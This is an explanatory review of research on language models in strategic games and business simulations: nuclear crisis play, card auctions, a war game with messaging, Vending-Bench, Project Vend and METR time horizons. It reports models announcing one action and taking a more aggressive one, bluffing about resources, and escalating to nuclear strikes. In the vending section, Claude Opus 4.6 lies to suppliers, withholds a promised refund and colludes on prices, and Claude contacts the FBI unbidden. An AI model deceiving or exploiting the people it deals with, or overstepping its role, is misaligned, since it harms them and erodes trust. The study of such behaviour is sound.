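Payne then had models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. No humans played, and the game has no known best strategy, so the results only compare the models with each other.

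On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next action. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. For analysis, Payne gave each action a number, such as 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions.

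| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them. In games with a fixed end, it always escalated to tactical nuclear weapons or beyond. Chance would produce such a large change in its results about 6% of the time. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have caused the change.

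In several cases, a model's written reasoning was better than the decision that followed. In one game without a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was aware of the situation but wasn't yet correcting its behaviour, and then carried on as before. In a crisis with a twelve-turn limit, Claude had a large lead after GPT-5.2 failed to follow through on a nuclear threat. On turn 11, Claude noted that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance, but forecast only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

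Payne concludes from such cases that models recognise danger and still predict restraint. But a forecaster who sees a 20% risk should mention it and predict the more likely outcome, so a few wrong forecasts don't show that the reasoning failed to influence the prediction. The average errors are more informative, and they support Payne's conclusion for GPT-5.2, whose forecasts were 43 points too low. Claude's were 6 points too high and Gemini's were 55 points too high, so neither generally expected too much restraint. In one of the most dramatic examples, Gemini forecast a nuclear threat just before being destroyed by GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into all-out war, so the example is weaker evidence than it seems.

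Models could mislead opponents by announcing one action and taking another. Claude's mild actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 on the scale were more aggressive than announced. Opponents could see this pattern in the record but didn't adapt. This looks like a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, though the same pattern could arise if Claude announced moderate intentions whatever it was about to do. The design also encouraged deception by asking for the announcement and the action separately.

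Threats rarely worked. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other reduced its aggression only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. A leader who cared about avoiding nuclear war would sometimes concede, which could be good strategy by Schelling's definition of winning. But every game in the simulation had a winner and a loser, which may have encouraged the models to treat any concession as defeat.

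### Bidding and bluffing with limited money

Games about resources are easier to score than simulated crises. In *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026), four players collect sets of four animal cards over 50 to 60 turns. They buy cards at auction or challenge another player for a card that both hold. The challenger offers money cards face down, some of which may be worth nothing. The other player can take the money unseen and give up the card, or make a hidden counteroffer, in which case the higher offer wins. A player's final score is the total value of their completed sets multiplied by the number of sets. Three sets worth 1,250 together therefore score 3,750, while the two most valuable sets, worth 1,800 together, score 3,600.

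Seven inexpensive models played 242 games against each other and three programs that followed fixed rules. No humans played, and the players couldn't chat. Gemini 3 Flash won 73% of its games among the 98 used for the main ranking. The best fixed-rule program, which counted cards and estimated how much money the other players had, won 54% and ranked above six of the seven models. An average player in a four-player game would win 25%.

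The models received the same information as the programs, but as text instead of exact data, so some of their mistakes may have been failures to keep track of numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which finished last, sometimes bid more than it had, and once challenged an opponent when it had no money cards. DeepSeek v3.2 raised its own bid from 10 to 850 while nobody else was bidding, but the simple programs also raised their own bids often, because an auction ended only when everyone passed in the same round. Models rarely bid more than they had, and even the worst offender did so in only 1.2% of auctions. Poor use of money was a bigger problem. In a typical game, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.77 points for each coin it spent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.23.

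Players that bluffed more often didn't tend to win more. Gemini 3 Flash bluffed, offering only worthless cards, in 9% of its challenges, compared with 26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 27% for the card-counting program. The choice of whom to bluff matters more. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 51% of the hidden offers it received, so a bluff against it had a fair chance of working, whereas the card-counting program accepted no hidden offers. In the games that Müller and Müller describe, Gemini 3 Flash bluffed opponents who had run out of money and made large offers to rich ones. This is strategic competence in the sense of adapting to the opponent, and it doesn't depend on persuasive language.

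All the models were cheap and ran with little reasoning, so the results are weak evidence of what leading models could do. Longer reasoning also did not guarantee good play. The two best models were Gemini 3 Flash, which produced about 1,500 tokens per decision, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which produced about 80.

### Why so few offers were accepted

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) added conversation to a two-player war game. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, played 54 matches against each other on a small map where each side saw only what was near its own units. A player could win by destroying the enemy base with tanks or by saving 25 units of uranium and launching a nuclear weapon. Players could not see each other's uranium stocks. Each model played between 3 and 15 matches, against different opponents, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

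The models sent 1,804 messages and many formal offers, nearly all of which failed:

| Offer | Made | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire for three turns | 46 | 3 |
| Ultimatum to surrender | 59 | 3 |
| Peace, ending the match as a draw | 14 | 1 |

The scoring explains much of the models' failure to make peace, which could otherwise be read as distrust. A win was worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a defeat nothing. A player with probability $p$ of winning can expect $3p$ points from playing on, so peace is worth accepting only if $p$ is below 1/3. If one player's chance is that low, the other's is above 2/3, and that player should prefer to continue. Two players who agree about the odds should therefore never make peace, unless they fear destroying each other. Surrendering to an ultimatum earned half a point, so it is worthwhile only if $p$ is below 1/6. A ceasefire stopped tanks but not nuclear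 launches, so it helped whichever side was closer to a bomb.

In the one match that ended in peace, DeepSeek V4 Pro persuaded its opponent, GLM 5.2, to accept a draw, but seeking a draw was probably poor strategy. DeepSeek had a working launch site and 24 units of uranium, one fewer than it needed, while GLM had 11. DeepSeek claimed to have 25 and demanded a draw, and GLM treated the threat as real and agreed. Ricci counts this as the only case of successful deterrence through communication. But the draw earned DeepSeek only 1 point, when it seems to have been about a turn away from winning 3. An ultimatum backed by the same bluff would also have earned it 3 points if GLM had accepted.

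Messages were otherwise a poor guide to the state of the game. Near the end, 28% of messages from the eventual loser and 27% from the eventual winner included a threat or a boast. Models mentioned building a tank in 41% of the turns in which they built one, but mentioned building a nuclear launch site in only 14% of the turns in which they did. They may have been concealing the launch sites, or they may have chosen to write about something else. A program sorted the messages by looking for particular words, so it could have missed indirect threats and admissions.

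About 58% of the models' illegal moves came from losing track of the board, such as giving orders to a unit that no longer existed. Only 5.6% of all moves were illegal, and the models that made more illegal moves didn't lose significantly more often.

### Running a shop

Running a business requires sensible decisions over many months, even when no single decision is difficult. *Vending-Bench*, a 2025 paper by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs, tests this with a simulated vending machine. A model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock from suppliers by email and sets prices. Its score is its cash plus the value of its stock at the end.

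Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. One person played once and finished with $844, which is too little data for a fair human comparison. The results varied widely, and Claude's worst run ended at $476, less than it had started with. Models often went wrong after assuming that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's memory filling up, so lack of space doesn't explain them.

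Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The first Project Vend report, from June 2025, describes how it lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, told customers to pay into an account it had invented, sold metal cubes at a loss, and let customers talk it into discounts. In the clearest case of a model not following its own good advice, Claude agreed that employee discounts made little sense when nearly all its customers were employees and announced that it would end them, but was offering them again within days.

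The second report, from December 2025, describes a shop that mostly made money. Anthropic had switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, but it had also provided better tools and made the model check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, so the improvement can't be credited to the newer models alone. Customers could still talk the business into mistakes. One employee nearly got it to agree to buy onions later at a fixed price, a kind of contract that a 1958 US law prohibits.

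The simulated version shows changes between generations more clearly, because every model gets the same tools. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or cheat. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished with under $600. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in early 2026. All three were far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn.

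Some of the later gains came from treating other parties more harshly. Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers to get lower prices, promised a customer a refund it didn't pay, and agreed on prices with competitors in a version with several vending machines. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. These tactics raise profits in a simulation that ends after a year and has no courts. They could ruin a real business, so a higher score is evidence that the model pursued its stated goal, but not necessarily that it has good business judgement.

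### Long tasks that don't fight back

Another common measure of long work is the time horizon reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and records which ones a model completes. It then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a task takes a person, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the model succeeds half of the time. If $\beta$ is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model should complete a third of the tasks that take a person eight hours. The horizon measures the length of the task for a person, not how long the model can keep working.

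Most of these tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* acknowledges that none of them requires interacting with other agents, and that competition would make strategic decisions matter more. Unlike an opponent, a software bug doesn't adapt to what the model does. A model can also retry a failed fix more easily than it can take back a bad opening offer.

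An opponent would also make the scale hard to define. A skilled programmer can fix a given bug in a fairly predictable time. A ten-minute negotiation, however, may be easy to win against a beginner and nearly impossible to win against an expert, so the length of the conversation is a poor measure of its difficulty. A longer time horizon is therefore good evidence that a model can keep a task on course, which the shopkeeping models often failed to do, but only indirect evidence that it would do well against someone trying to stop it.

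### Whether models can only articulate the average view

Russ McBride, who studies management at the University of California, Merced, uses the training objective to predict which parts of business strategy models can handle. McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, argues as follows:

- Training teaches a model the frequent patterns in its data more thoroughly than the rare ones.
- When the model writes, the software selects from the most probable continuations, so rare ideas seldom appear.
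- The most valuable strategies contradict what most people in an industry believe, so they are rare or absent in text.
- Models can therefore summarise and recombine known strategies but are very unlikely to produce a breakthrough.

*Mean Articulation Machines* ranks tasks by difficulty on this basis. Gathering options, combining opinions and applying standard frameworks are easy for a model. Analogies, simple business ideas and routine calculations are slightly harder. Reasoning about causes and proposing new strategies are difficult, and the hardest tasks are deciding under deep uncertainty, long-range planning and finding a true idea that contradicts many accepted facts. The main example is the first iPhone, which had no physical keyboard or removable battery when the industry considered both essential.

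Some evidence supports the first step. McBride cites a 2023 study in which models could decode text whose letters had been shifted by 13 places, a common cipher, but failed with shifts of 2 or 8, which follow an equally simple rule. In the shekel game, some models kept returning to a few conspicuous numbers, which is also consistent with a preference for familiar choices.

The second step is weaker. A model chooses text that is probable given everything before it, so an unusual situation can make an unusual action probable. In the number game, o3 changed its choice according to the opponent, and Gemini 3 Flash did the same with its offers in Cattle Trade, so neither gave everyone the same average answer. Outcome training weakens the step further because it makes text that led to success more probable, even if people seldom write it. McBride discusses training on human preferences but bases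 the argument mainly on how often patterns appear in text, so the argument applies better to base models than to the reasoning models that companies now sell.

The ranking of tasks also only partly fits the evidence. *Mean Articulation Machines* places long-range planning near the limit and reports that models fall well behind classical planning programs. That was true of earlier models, but in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved more problems than the best classical program. The gap between models' scores on Vending-Bench 2 and the estimated $63,000 suggests that running a business over many months is still hard for them.

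Project Vend points to a different weakness from the one McBride describes. The average view among shopkeepers is that one shouldn't sell goods below cost or give a discount to everyone who asks. Claude could state this advice but didn't follow it consistently. The shop would have done better if it had, so the model's problem was failing to carry out ordinary strategy rather than failing to invent a new one.

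None of these studies tests the claim about breakthroughs. McBride notes that no benchmark measures the ability of machines or people to produce ideas that are new, workable and contrary to accepted belief. The iPhone was chosen as an example after it succeeded, and many products that defied their industry failed. A fair test would have people and models propose unconventional strategies before anyone knew the results, then compare how often each group's proposals worked.
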